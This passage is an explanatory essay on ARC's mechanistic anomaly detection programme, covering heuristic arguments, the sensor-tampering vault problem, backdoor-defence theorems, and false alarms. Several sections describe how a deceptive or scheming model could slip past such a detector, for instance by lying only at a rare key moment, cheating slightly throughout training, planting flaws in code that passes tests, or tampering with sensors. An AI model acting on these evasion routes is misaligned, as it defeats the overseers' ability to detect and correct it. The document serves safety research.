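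A debate between two sides seems like a natural remedy, but Christiano and colleagues show that it can fail. A finite version of their example has 300 terms equal to 2 and 600 equal to −1, which again add up to 0. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns to calculate one term each. After 300 turns each, the estimate is

$$300 \times 2 - 300 \times 1 = 300.$$

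The first debater wins because every positive term has twice the effect of a negative one. Here the second debater can eventually correct the estimate with the remaining 300 terms, but in the original example the sum is infinite and the estimate grows without limit. Proven bounds don't solve the problem either. The same paper constructs a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but well-chosen arguments can push its estimate back and forth between those two values forever.

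Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate must account for how the arguments were selected. If a determined advocate could find no stronger argument than the one presented, that is also evidence, but their estimator has no access to it. They still consider its estimates reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they think the failures to converge may affect only badly behaved quantities. They write that if the failures turned out to be general, the whole project would be in question.

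In a learned search, the optimiser can do the cherry-picking without anyone intending it. The loss rule asks for an explanation that gives a low estimate of the average loss. Suppose the default estimate is 8, four mechanisms each lower the loss by 2.5, and a fifth raises it by 2.5. The true average is

$$8 - 4 \times 2.5 + 2.5 = 0.5.$$

A search for the lowest estimate would keep the four helpful mechanisms and leave out the harmful one, giving an estimate of −2. Comparing this estimate with the measured average would expose the error. But an explanation with only three of the helpful mechanisms gives exactly 0.5, the measured average, even though it leaves out one helpful mechanism and the harmful one. The detector may then raise a false alarm when the missing helpful mechanism is at work. When the harmful mechanism is at work, the estimated loss is too low, so the detector may accept a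 good result that tampering produced.

Surprise accounting is only a partial remedy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it would steer the search towards short arguments and away from long lists of calculated terms, but wouldn't stop the estimator from being misled. It would heavily penalise the list of 5,000 positive terms. But in the loss example, it would give a better score to three mechanisms than to five if the score depended only on the average.

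ARC's later requirement that the same explanation be used to answer randomly chosen questions should help more, because an omission that balances out for one average will usually cause errors in others. But ARC also describes a plan to train the model until its estimated risk of catastrophe is low. Training would then favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates. Good accuracy on random questions wouldn't protect against that, so the plan calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

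### Scrambled weights

In the cases so far, the search could find the relevant structure in the weights if it looked in the right place, but cryptography suggests it may not always be able to. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart.

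In the worst case for mechanistic anomaly detection, someone has scrambled two predictors that always produce the same footage, one by tracking the diamond and the other by a quite different method. No efficient search can then tell from the finished weights which is which. If the search recorded the outputs as a general regularity, the detector would miss tampering, and if it recorded them as a list, the detector would flag every input not on the list. ARC's account concludes that analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, which is a claim about what is possible, not about what gradient descent normally does.

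ARC's main reason for building the explanation during training is that whenever the model learns a new fact, the same fact goes into the explanation. The fact might be that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, or that a certain Go position calls for a certain kind of move. If a harmful plan later depends on a fact that the model has learned and people don't know, the estimator will have that fact too. According to this account, extracting all such facts from a finished model is completely infeasible, but extracting them during training is likely possible.

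The record of training helps the search only if it shows the structure being formed. If an attacker put an already scrambled program into the training data and the model memorised it, the record would contain only the scrambled version.

The search also has to start early, because large language models first learn to predict text, which may take most of the compute, and only later learn particular tasks, such as guarding a diamond. The search would have to begin by explaining why the model predicts text well. ARC expects that a good enough explanation could then be adapted to a particular task as easily as the model itself, since limited further training is enough to turn general abilities into specific ones. Matolcsi finds this theoretically possible but very daunting.

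A developer might also reuse a base model from years earlier that has no explanation from its original training. According to Matolcsi, ARC thought this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

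## Could tampering fit the explanation even when the search succeeds?

Even if the search avoids all these errors and π correctly describes how the model produces its good-looking outputs on the trusted data, tampering could still go undetected if it worked by a mechanism that π already describes. Readers of ARC's 2022 proposal raised this possibility in several forms, and Christiano usually replied by asking for a concrete case.

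### Circuits and diamonds

Ramana Kumar's objection contrasts two explanations of the same footage. The first is that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the predictor models both roughly as a human would. The second is that certain circuits in the network turn certain inputs into an image of a diamond. The explanation π has to be of the second kind, so it describes circuits in detail but refers to diamonds only through whatever stands in for them in the network.

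In the discussion of ARC's post, Kumar suggests two ways tampering could still fit the explanation. A group of circuits might behave like object permanence on the trusted data without being about objects. Or the network might have its own diamond-like concept that people would reject if they understood it. In either case, the circuits could run as usual on a new input where the diamond is gone, and π would still apply. Vikrant Varma similarly suggests that the model's predictions might rest on an alien philosophy with a slightly different notion of object permanence, which a clever robber could exploit.

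Christiano was willing to assume that the network's concepts are as strange as possible. But π still has to include which activations are related and how those relations produce the picture, not just the claim that the predictor works. The detector also tests parts of π, so Kumar's scenario defeats the detector only if every sub-explanation that is good enough for the trusted data also covers the tampered input.

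Christiano asked what would be happening in such a vault, and which circuit would produce the picture in both cases. The answer could use fictional physics. He tentatively thought that no such case exists, and neither commenter described one in the detail he wanted.

A crude predictor shows why it is hard to construct a case where tampering fits the explanation. Suppose a circuit repeats the image of the diamond in the next frame whenever nothing in the picture has moved. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the circuit still repeats the image, and the prediction is right because the fake looks the same. The explanation π covers this case, so the detector has no step to drop. But the same predictor would wrongly forecast a diamond if the robber left the vault empty. To get both cases right, it has to compute something about the fake, and π may then contain a step that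 the detector can drop.

This makes Christiano's position plausible for capable predictors but doesn't prove it. A predictor might get both cases right through a single computation with no obvious place to separate them. Number theory has an example of such a computation, and it is the best candidate so far for what Kumar had in mind.

### A decision that never varied

Varma's other objection was that a model's reasoning about deception already belongs to π, and Christiano answered that a sub-explanation can replace the outcome of that reasoning with a constant. A formula shows how this works. Let $b$ be what the model believes about the diamond, and let $h$ be its decision to tell the truth or to lie:

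$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } h = \text{truth},\\ \text{"safe"} & \text{if } h = \text{lie}.\end{cases}$$

On the trusted data, $h$ is always "truth", and the answers vary only because $b$ varies. A sub-explanation can therefore replace $h$ with the constant "truth" and still account for every trusted answer. If the model believes on a new input that the diamond will be stolen but decides to lie, it answers "safe". With $h$ fixed at "truth", the answer would have been "stolen", so the sub-explanation doesn't account for "safe" and the detector flags the input.

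The argument doesn't depend on why the model decides to lie. ARC also imagines a model that predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. At a key moment, the model might conclude that the simulators are about to introduce an error, and predict accordingly. If that conclusion never affected its predictions on the trusted data, a sub-explanation can omit it, just as it can omit the decision to lie.

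In the interview with Filan, Xu made a similar argument about the day-50 model and generalized it into the rule that anything constant in training that later takes a different value counts as a new mechanism. The drawback is that many harmless things are also constant in training.

The argument also depends on which behaviour π explains. Suppose π explains why the model's code passes its tests, and on a new input the model writes code that passes but contains a hidden flaw. An honest model would also have written code that passes, so fixing the decision at "truth" still correctly predicts a pass, and the detector may miss the sabotage. To catch it, π would have to explain something that differs between honest and dishonest code, and developers may not know what that is.

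### The same motive all along

A scheming model's reasoning can also be described so broadly that it stays the same when the model betrays its users. Filan suggested to Xu that if "the same reasoning" is broad enough to include a person who learns a new board game, it may also include a model that has always been waiting until it can take over. Matolcsi later made the same objection to ARC's plan. On this view, a schemer always does whatever is most useful at the moment for gaining power in the long term, which explains both its good behavior in training and its later betrayal.

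If π consisted only of that motive, it would cover both kinds of behaviour, and the detector would miss the betrayal. But the rule takes the least favourable sub-explanation, so a broad explanation does no harm if a narrower one is available. Here the narrower one is the constant decision to behave well, plus the ordinary computations that follow from it. So Matolcsi's objection holds only if the detector isn't allowed to use the narrower explanation, or if the search never separated the decision from the rest, which would be another case of merged mechanisms.

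ARC can't allow every narrow version, because the detector would then raise too many false alarms. Matolcsi thought some rule for which versions to allow might catch schemers without flagging too much else, but never understood why ARC believed such a rule had to exist. Nobody has specified the set of allowed sub-explanations precisely enough to settle whether one does.

Matolcsi's other point, which is harder to answer, is that a deceptive model may already have done small subversive things in training that nobody noticed, so its later betrayal wouldn't be entirely new. If the model lied in 2% of the trusted cases, replacing $h$ with the constant "truth" accounts for only 98% of the trusted answers. With a tolerance of 1%, this sub-explanation no longer qualifies, and the later lie may go undetected. A tolerance of 3% would restore it, but developers who believe their data are clean have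 no reason to choose 3%.

Christiano's argument assumes that the decision was constant, or nearly so. Matolcsi doubts that any dataset can be both diverse enough to train on and free of misbehaviour by the model. If that is right, Christiano's argument still helps against a model that waits for one dramatic opportunity, but much less against a model that cheats a little all the time.

### Is the approach falsifiable?

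Kumar also argued that ARC had made its approach impossible to refute. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond and "knows" that the diamond isn't safe, while the usual explanation still applies. But if the predictor knows about the theft, its forecast depends on that knowledge, so the usual explanation doesn't apply. Kumar suspected that ARC had defined knowledge as whatever its explanations can detect, and then declared the problem solved.

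Christiano replied that the plan could fail in many ordinary ways. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to decide whether an explanation applies to a given input, or no efficient way to find one. The plan also depends on the philosophical claim that if every small argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to a new input, then the model doesn't know that anything unusual is happening. He offered three ways to test this claim.

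People could look for a model that seems, intuitively, to know the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. They could also look, without relying on the idea of what a model knows, for a plausible case in which gradient descent produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, and no argument distinguishes this from normal behaviour. Once the method exists, they could test it on planted backdoors, sensor tampering and natural cases where one behaviour has two causes. Christiano thinks success in these tests would be better evidence than most alignment methods can offer, because there is no particular reason for the method to stop working at about human level.

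This answers the charge that nothing could count against the approach, but all three tests are hard to carry out without a formal definition of a heuristic argument. Christiano admitted this and compared the situation to a three-step plan whose third step is hard to judge until the first is finished. According to a 2026 account by a researcher at ARC, the first step is still unfinished in the sense that the researcher can't begin to describe how the detector would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

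### Primes and their impostors

Christiano's replies rely on the conjecture that some efficient program can always tell two clearly distinct mechanisms apart. An easy case is a circuit that outputs 1 if either $A$ or $B$ is true, where the program only has to check both. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the hardest known case is the Fermat primality test, which 561 passes although it isn't prime.

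To test whether $n$ is prime, a computer picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$, and $n$ passes if $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Most numbers that aren't prime soon fail. For example, 341 passes with $a=2$ but not with $a=3$. *Primes — Probably*, a section of an online textbook, calls the exceptions, which pass for every $a$, Carmichael numbers. One example is 561 ($3 \times 11 \times 17$).

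Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. If $p$ is a prime that doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. The same is true of $a^{n-1}$ if $n-1$ is a multiple of $p-1$. When $n$ is prime, its only prime factor is $n$ itself, so the condition holds automatically. For 561 it has to hold for three separate factors:

$$\frac{560}{2} = 280, \qquad \frac{560}{10} = 56, \qquad \frac{560}{16} = 35.$$

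All three happen to be whole numbers, so 561 passes by coincidence. Such coincidences are rare, with only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000 compared with 1,229 primes. But there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers. *Two Contradictory Conjectures Concerning Carmichael Numbers* (Granville and Pomerance, 2001) recounts a proof by Alford, Granville and Pomerance that there are more than $x^{2/7}$ of them up to $x$, once $x$ is large enough.

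In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to footage of happy people, a prime to people who really are happy, and a Carmichael number to tampering. The danger comes from combining the test with a search. Someone who picks numbers at random and keeps those that pass will nearly always get primes. But if they search for a number between 3 and 10,000 that passes with every $a$ and is also the sum of two positive cubes, they will get 1,729, which is $1^3+12^3$ and a Carmichael number. No prime above 2 is such a sum, because $x^3+y^3$ always has $x+y$ as a factor. An AI that searches for plans with good-looking footage could end up with tampering in the same way, if the honest plans don't meet its other requirements.

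A stronger test, known as Rabin–Miller, separates the two cases. If $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1, the computer halves the exponent and looks again. The new remainder must be a square root of 1, and when $n$ is prime the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1. For 561 and $a=2$, the remainders are

$$2^{560} \to 1, \qquad 2^{280} \to 1, \qquad 2^{140} \to 67.$$

Since $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than $1$ and $-1$, so 561 can't be prime.

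So the best candidate for a counterexample to the conjecture fails, and another that ARC also discusses fails in a similar way. The determinant of a table of numbers is a sum of products, and it can be zero because every product contains a zero or because nonzero products cancel out. For a two-by-two table, the determinant is $ad-bc$. It is zero for $a=2$, $b=4$, $c=3$, $d=6$, because $12-12=0$, and also for any table whose bottom row is all zeros. To find out which case applies, one can replace the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculate. The determinant stays zero if every product contains a zero, and almost certainly becomes nonzero otherwise.

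Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to tell them apart, but he still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about all computations would have consequences throughout mathematics, and most claims that sweeping are false. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence until someone defines "clearly distinct", because people can dismiss a counterexample by deciding that the pair was really one mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents evidence that several structurally different circuits in one language model can each be a sparse, complete and faithful account of the same task. A difference in structure may therefore not be enough to make two mechanisms distinct, which makes the term look harder to define.

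### A test that exists but is hard to find

The conjecture is only that a distinguishing program exists. A detector also has to find it, and the history of primality testing suggests this could be hard. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they learned, in the 1970s, how to extend it to tell primes from Carmichael numbers. An automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have to make that discovery without being given any facts about numbers, which ARC considers difficult.

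ARC hoped a few extra instructions, such as "randomise these parts of the calculation", might be enough. If the instructions were shorter than the original test, a search that could find the test might also find the instructions. This seemed plausible for one of the stronger tests, which replaces $a$ with an expression containing an unknown, but ARC had no general method.

A later theorem makes the gap between existence and discovery precise. It comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function, and then an input is chosen at random to be the trigger. The attacker then builds a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the first almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random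 input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing time can nearly always win if the two functions disagree rarely enough. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing time can do barely better than chance when the functions are circuits of moderate size. The attacker's original circuit is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking outputs. The altered circuit uses a version of the key that doesn't work at the trigger, and is hard-coded to give the opposite output there.

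This doesn't refute the conjecture, because an efficient test for the trigger exists. Anyone with the full key could compute the original output and compare it with the altered one. The defender just can't derive this test from the scrambled circuit. If a search did produce an explanation that listed the written-in output as a separate step, the detector could drop that step. The theorem is therefore more an obstacle to finding the explanation from a finished model than to using it.

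ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concludes that catching a deceptive model in the act is infeasible in the worst case, but might become feasible for a defender who knows how the model was trained. The secret key in the game corresponds to that knowledge. The analogy is loose, because the trigger in the game is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to act. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce anything as exact as this construction, although trained networks are already obscure enough for ARC to take the problem seriously.

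A much simpler example, which Thomas Read found, shows how an accurate description can cover a trigger if it is in the wrong form. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of its $n$ input bits are both 1. Read's altered version differs from it on exactly one input, where every bit is 1 except the last. For 30 bits, that is one input in about a billion. With four bits, the altered formula is

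$$\big((x_1 \text{ or } x_4x_2)\,x_2 \text{ or } x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

One might hope to notice the trigger because some gate in the formula receives an unusual combination of inputs. But on random inputs, every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, however long the formula is. A detector that checked the gates one by one would find nothing odd. The same function can also be written as

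$$x_1x_2x_3 \text{ or } x_4x_3,$$

and now the first term is conspicuous, because in the 30-bit version it would almost never be 1. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might rewrite the formula before it looks for anything unusual. An explanation would presumably have to do the same for a network.

### If the mechanisms can't be told apart

If the conjecture is false for sensor tampering, even perfect labels couldn't teach a model to recognise it. This differs from the problem in the backdoor game, where a suitable program exists and labels might help to find it.

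ARC points out that most other approaches to alignment would have serious problems too. Rewarding honest answers can't help a model that has no way to work them out. People could use interpretability research to learn everything the model computes and still be unable to classify its plans. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would also fail if the best plans came from a predictor that nobody could question. It might fail more safely, though, by producing weaker systems rather than tampering.

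In such a case, the model wouldn't know, in any ordinary sense, that it was tampering. One could say that this isn't a failure of alignment, since even a well-meaning person can cause a disaster by mistake. Christiano was reluctant to accept this argument as long as "knowledge" has no clear definition, because an AI that disempowers people without knowing it is still a catastrophe.

ARC considered three ways to manage without the conjecture. One is to make tampering harder than the intended task by using many redundant sensors and having other AI systems look for weaknesses. This would help for a while, but a sufficiently successful takeover could rewrite whatever the sensors recorded. ARC was also uneasy about a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stopped them.

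Another approach is to make the sensors robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident. A system that tampers would then have to do so on purpose, and the part that proposes the plan might have to represent the difference between tampering and normal operation, even if the predictor doesn't. ARC had no argument that it must, but the Fermat example doesn't easily carry over to this setting, which at least hints that the problem may be different.

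The last option is to check that the AI understands its situation. Primality is close to a bare fact about a number, whereas a theft has many parts that an AI with a working model of the vault could describe. Developers could ask the AI about those parts and monitor how hard it is to train it to answer honestly. If this became much harder as the AI improved, that would be a warning that the AI's predictions no longer depended on anything people could ask about.

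## Would harmless but new situations set off the alarm?

A detector that could tell all mechanisms apart could still raise false alarms, because good behaviour can also come from a new mechanism. When π lacks a mechanism or splits one too finely, the detector raises false alarms on familiar inputs, and a better explanation or a lower tolerance can remove many of them. But if the world changes after the developers collect the trusted data, the detector can flag harmless inputs even when the explanation is complete and correct. ARC considers these false alarms much more severe.

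### Three routes to the same footage

Christiano's 2022 post illustrates the problem with a causal graph in which the diamond can appear safe by three routes:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Somebody tries to steal it, but a clever defence stops them.
- Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

The routes without a theft all lead to the same event, "the diamond is safe", which makes the camera and the pressure plate look normal. Tampering affects the sensors directly, without passing through that event.

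Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data. The absence of robbers then explains all of the trusted behaviour, so the detector can drop both defence and tampering from the explanation, however low the tolerance is. If the AI later stops a robber, what remains of the explanation doesn't account for the diamond's safe appearance, and the detector flags the input, just as it would after tampering. Even if the predictor forecasts the defence perfectly and π describes it correctly, nothing in the trusted data favours defence over tampering. The loss rule doesn't help either, because the search only has to account for the trusted data, which doesn't require it to include defence and leave out tampering.

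Developers could stage robberies while they collect the trusted data. If successful defences made up 2% of the trusted behaviour and the tolerance were 1%, the detector could no longer drop them, as long as π treated them as one mechanism. But staged robberies also create more chances for tampering to get into the data, and they cover only the kinds of attack someone thought of.

### How new is too new?

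Vaniver, a commenter on ARC's post, argued that the typical important task requires an unusual reason for success. A safe cure for a previously incurable cancer, for example, can't work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, even if they are healthy for a new one. Vaniver wasn't sure this answer would extend to something like a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy. There are no trusted examples of what a working one looks like.

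Explaining less of the system is one way to allow new reasons for health or safety. In the interview with Filan, Xu divides the system into a policy that proposes actions, a predictor that forecasts the footage, and a network that judges whether the footage shows a diamond. Filan asks what would happen if the devil appeared and the AI had to win a game of chess to keep the diamond. If π covers the policy, the detector may raise an alarm because the AI has never had to think about chess. Xu suggests leaving the policy out and testing only the predictor and the judge. That would remove alarms about new thinking but not about new events, since the predictor must still forecast that the diamond stays in the vault because of a chess game. Xu agrees that this is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

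In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's nanobots down before they leave the vault, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary around the "usual reason" for the diamond staying in the vault would include this case and exclude sensor tampering.

Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC agreed that cases like this would probably cause false alarms, but they disagreed about how often. Matolcsi expected one whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill, while others thought it would take something stranger. Matolcsi wasn't sure the disagreement was real, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict. An ARC researcher listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the biggest objections in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*,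 Matolcsi's critique of the plan.

Whether a harmless new situation sets off the alarm depends on how general the mechanisms in π are. If π contains the general fact that a thick enough wall stops a drill, a new drill won't set it off, just as larger numbers won't if the model adds them with its usual algorithm. If π instead contains a separate fact for each drill, the new one will. Ordinary changes can also be a problem. Xu mentions a model that has only seen dates before 2024. If π includes the fact that a check on the year always gave the same result, the detector could raise an alarm at the first date in 2024.

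### Where the causes meet

ARC's main remedy from 2022 uses two sensors. With only one, "the normal reason" for a good reading includes everything that led up to it, and nothing identifies the diamond's safety as the part that matters. With two, a detector can trace both readings back to their nearest shared cause. That cause is the safe diamond if the defence succeeded, but the safe diamond isn't among the causes if there was tampering.

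In Xu's example of the normal case, the diamond is present in half of the trusted data, and a camera and a scale each report it half the time. If the two sensors were unrelated, both would report a diamond 25% of the time. They actually do so 50% of the time, because the same diamond affects both. π has to explain this extra agreement.

The detector still looks for the least favourable sub-explanation that covers almost all of the trusted behaviour. ARC adds the condition that the sub-explanation must also account for each sensor's reading on the new input individually, though it doesn't have to account for their agreement. The table shows which links in the causal graph the detector must then keep.

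| Link in the explanation | After a defence | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Must keep | Must keep |
| Defence → diamond safe | Must keep | Can drop |
| Diamond safe → each reading | Must keep | Must keep |
| Diamond safe → agreement | Must keep | Must keep |
| Tampering → each reading | Can drop | Must keep |
| Tampering → agreement | Can drop | Can drop |
| Result | Agreement explained, input passes | Agreement unexplained, input flagged |

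After a defence, the detector has to keep the defence in the explanation, because nothing else accounts for the individual readings. Once the explanation includes a safe diamond, it also accounts for their agreement, through a link that the trusted data already require. After tampering, the detector has to keep the two links from tampering to the individual readings, but it drops the link from tampering to their agreement, because neither the trusted data nor the individual readings require it.

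Filan was puzzled by the idea of explaining why each sensor reports a diamond without explaining why both do, and Xu conceded that it sounds absurd. It makes more sense as a statement about covariance. Write 1 for a sensor that reports a diamond and 0 for one that doesn't. Each averages 0.5 on the trusted data, and if both report a diamond on a new input, the product of their deviations from that average is

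$$(1-0.5)(1-0.5) = 0.25.$$

The average of this product on the trusted data is also 0.25, the difference between 50% and 25%. An explanation can account for each deviation separately without containing a relation between them that accounts for the product. The detector checks for that relation rather than whether both sensors report a diamond.

Xu also describes how the test would affect the choice of plans. A robber appears for the first time, and the AI can flip any of five levers at a cost of one dollar each. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. The cheapest plan with good readings is to tamper with both sensors for two dollars, but the cheapest plan that also passes the test is to build the wall for three dollars.

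Xu doesn't mind if the AI flips all five levers, since the diamond is then safe anyway. But the rule in ARC's post seems to flag that plan. The detector could use the tampering links to account for the individual readings, drop the wall from its explanation, and leave the agreement among them unexplained.

The remedy also depends on how π groups its steps. Let $n$, $d$ and $t$ be the contributions to each reading from an undisturbed diamond, a defended diamond and tampering. The product of the readings is $(n+d+t)^2$. If π lists every term of the expanded product separately, the detector can drop $d^2$ as easily as $t^2$, and the defence sets off an alarm. If the predictor calculates $s = n+d$ and derives both readings from $s$, π can contain the single term $s^2$, which the detector has to keep because it needs that term for the trusted data. The predictor therefore needs something like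 "the diamond is safe" as an intermediate step, and the search has to keep that step without splitting it up.

A good fake could cause the opposite error, an unnoticed theft. If the fake looks right to the camera and has the right weight, a single object causes both readings. A predictor that represents only "a diamond-like object on the plate" then gives the detector nothing to drop. A third sensor that measured how well the stone conducts heat might reveal the difference. ARC treats the two sensors as the simplest case and says the real world has a far richer set of relationships.

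Filan raised the AI's purpose as another possible common cause: it wants both sensors to report a diamond. Xu answered that the mechanisms have to be more detailed and include how the particular action affects each sensor, but found this area confusing.

The AI might also improve the sensors. Suppose two people watch the footage, and the AI keeps them healthy and alert. They will probably agree more often. Filan asked whether the detector would flag such harmless help. Xu wasn't sure, but described a cautious baseline in which people design every upgrade themselves. If they add a sixth camera to the first five, the AI ignores it until they have collected new trusted data with all six. They can use the old cameras to check the new one, as long as they don't replace everything at once.

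ARC proposed a small grid world where researchers could try to distinguish protection from tampering. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras that report only colours, and a robot can push the diamond and various rocks around. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The robot can either trap the robber or arrange for rocks of the right colour and weight to take the diamond's place.

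In 2022, ARC thought the two-sensor approach was plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but set the approach aside until it knew more about how explanations and attribution would work. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he still hopes to define loss functions by the causes of regularities, but that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

### Half-finished tampering

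By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had a related proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI does only half the work of tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty plate, whereas half-protecting the diamond may let the robber succeed but will leave the cameras in agreement.

In Xu's lever example, one plan flips levers four and five while the robber steals the diamond. If lever four is left out, one sensor reports a diamond and the other doesn't. Another plan builds the wall with the first three levers. If any one of those is left out, there is no wall, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors correctly report that it has gone. A detector could therefore delete parts of a proposed plan, use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show, and flag the plan if any version leads to contradictory readings. The defence doesn't have to resemble anything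 in the trusted data, so even the nanobots could pass.

Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever and could be useful in some cases, but has four doubts about it. One is that nobody knows how to carry it out within ARC's programme. If the AI wrote its plans in English, the developers could delete sentences, but this is harder when the plans are in a code that only the AI can read. Matolcsi expects that even crude deletions might reveal something, as might adding noise to a model's activations, and considers such experiments very promising. But they don't need heuristic arguments, and Matolcsi never saw why heuristic arguments would be especially good for this.

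The number of possible deletions is another difficulty. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets, and each extra step doubles that number. Matolcsi is less worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing subsets without trying them all.

Matolcsi also asks what happens if the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds a second AI to do it. Deleting half of that plan might leave only an advertisement that nobody answers, so the cameras would agree and correctly show an empty plate. A possible solution is to delete parts of the explanation instead. The explanation might include separate steps for the hired people tampering with each camera, so removing either step would produce a contradiction. But an honest plan also depends on many facts, such as the strength of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted footage would still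 make sense if the detector deleted gravity from the explanation.

The detector may still raise a false alarm when a robber would attack the cameras as well as the diamond. Suppose an honest AI locks the door, guards the first camera and guards the second. If the detector deletes the first two actions, the robber takes the diamond and makes the first camera show a fake image, while the second camera shows an empty plate. The readings contradict each other, so the detector flags a plan that would have protected everything. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The weakness is serious for a vault, since a capable robber has good reason to attack the cameras.

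### Comparing with a slow, trusted model

The other remedies try to define normal behaviour using the trusted data and the sensors. ARC also studies an easier problem, safe distillation, which defines normal behaviour by comparison with a second model. The developers have a fast model they don't trust and a slow model they trust even in new situations. An anomaly is an input on which the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't. If both models would send the same nanobots, that defence counts as normal even if it is unprecedented.

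Running the slow model on every input would take too long, so ARC wants to estimate its answer from the fast model's internal computation. The search looks for an explanation π of why the two models usually agree, meaning one for which

$$G\big(E_{x \sim D}\big[\lVert M_{\text{fast}}(x) - M_{\text{slow}}(x)\rVert^2\big] \mid \pi\big)$$

is low. For a new input, the estimator receives π and a complete record of what the fast model computed, and estimates the slow model's output. If the reason for their agreement still holds, the estimate should be close to the fast model's actual output. If it doesn't hold, the two may differ. A full solution would do more than raise an alarm, because the developers could use the estimate in place of the suspicious answer.

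Comparing the two models' answers is simplest when a question has one right answer. There may be many good ways to protect a diamond, so the fast model's plan can differ from the slow model's and still be good. For such tasks, the slow model would have to judge the fast model's plan instead of proposing its own. It would also have to be competent to judge nanobots, or it would have the same problem with new situations.

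Matolcsi's main objection is that nobody knows how to find an explanation of the agreement between the fast and slow models. For example, the fast model could be a strong chess-playing neural network and the slow one minimax, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes both sides play optimally. The two often choose the same move. To detect when the network deliberately plays a bad move, the estimator would need an account of how the network's activations correspond to parts of an astronomically large search. Matolcsi can't imagine what those correspondences would be.

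Matolcsi thinks more realistic pairs of models aren't much easier. The fast model might answer in a single forward pass, while the slow one reasons through many pages of text, searches the web and consults people. An explanation of why they agree would have to include facts about what the web contains and how people respond, which brings back the problem of empirical regularities.

Under Christiano's 2026 rule, the agreement between the network and minimax must have an explanation, because both are purely computational. But the rule doesn't give a method for finding this explanation, which would have to connect two very different ways of choosing a move.

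### Letting people decide

Developers could also allow these alarms and use Xu's process of inspecting flagged cases and accepting the harmless ones. Xu thinks this can work if the world changes slowly, the AI doesn't need to take actions that people don't understand, and reviewers can take their time. ARC's post argues similarly about deceptive alignment. If the detector flags a model's first attempt at betrayal, developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case, and a few unnecessary shutdowns may be tolerable.

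ARC says this isn't enough when a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or when people might be unable to judge a case even after the detector has flagged it. The second situation is especially likely in the original vault problem, where the detector tests plans before anyone carries them out, so there is nothing to inspect yet. ARC therefore says a solution for the vault has to handle new situations by itself, whereas for deceptive alignment it may be acceptable to flag them and rely on oversight.

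If the developers can't review flagged plans, they can reject them all. ARC points out that the AI could still outperform people, and in many cases could use plans nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera through the usual mechanism. How much it could achieve depends on how its cognition is organised.

But some emergencies leave no familiar options. Xu imagines a meteor heading for Earth. One AI responds with an unprecedented plan to deflect it, while another sees that people are distracted and starts a rebellion. A detector that flags everything new will flag both. The reviewers may have only hours to tell them apart, and if they reject both plans to be safe, the meteor will hit Earth.

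## How well do existing detectors catch planted anomalies?

Nobody has yet tested a detector built on an explanation found by search. Most detectors in existing experiments fit a statistical model to a network's activations on trusted data, and one measures whether a new input depends on the same parameters as the trusted inputs. The results provide evidence about the task, such as whether a second mechanism leaves traces inside a network, but little evidence about ARC's full method.

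In most of these experiments, researchers plant the anomaly by training a model to behave one way on ordinary inputs and another way when a certain cue is present. They therefore know which inputs a detector should flag.

### What AUROC measures

Most of the studies report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give normal inputs higher scores than anomalies.

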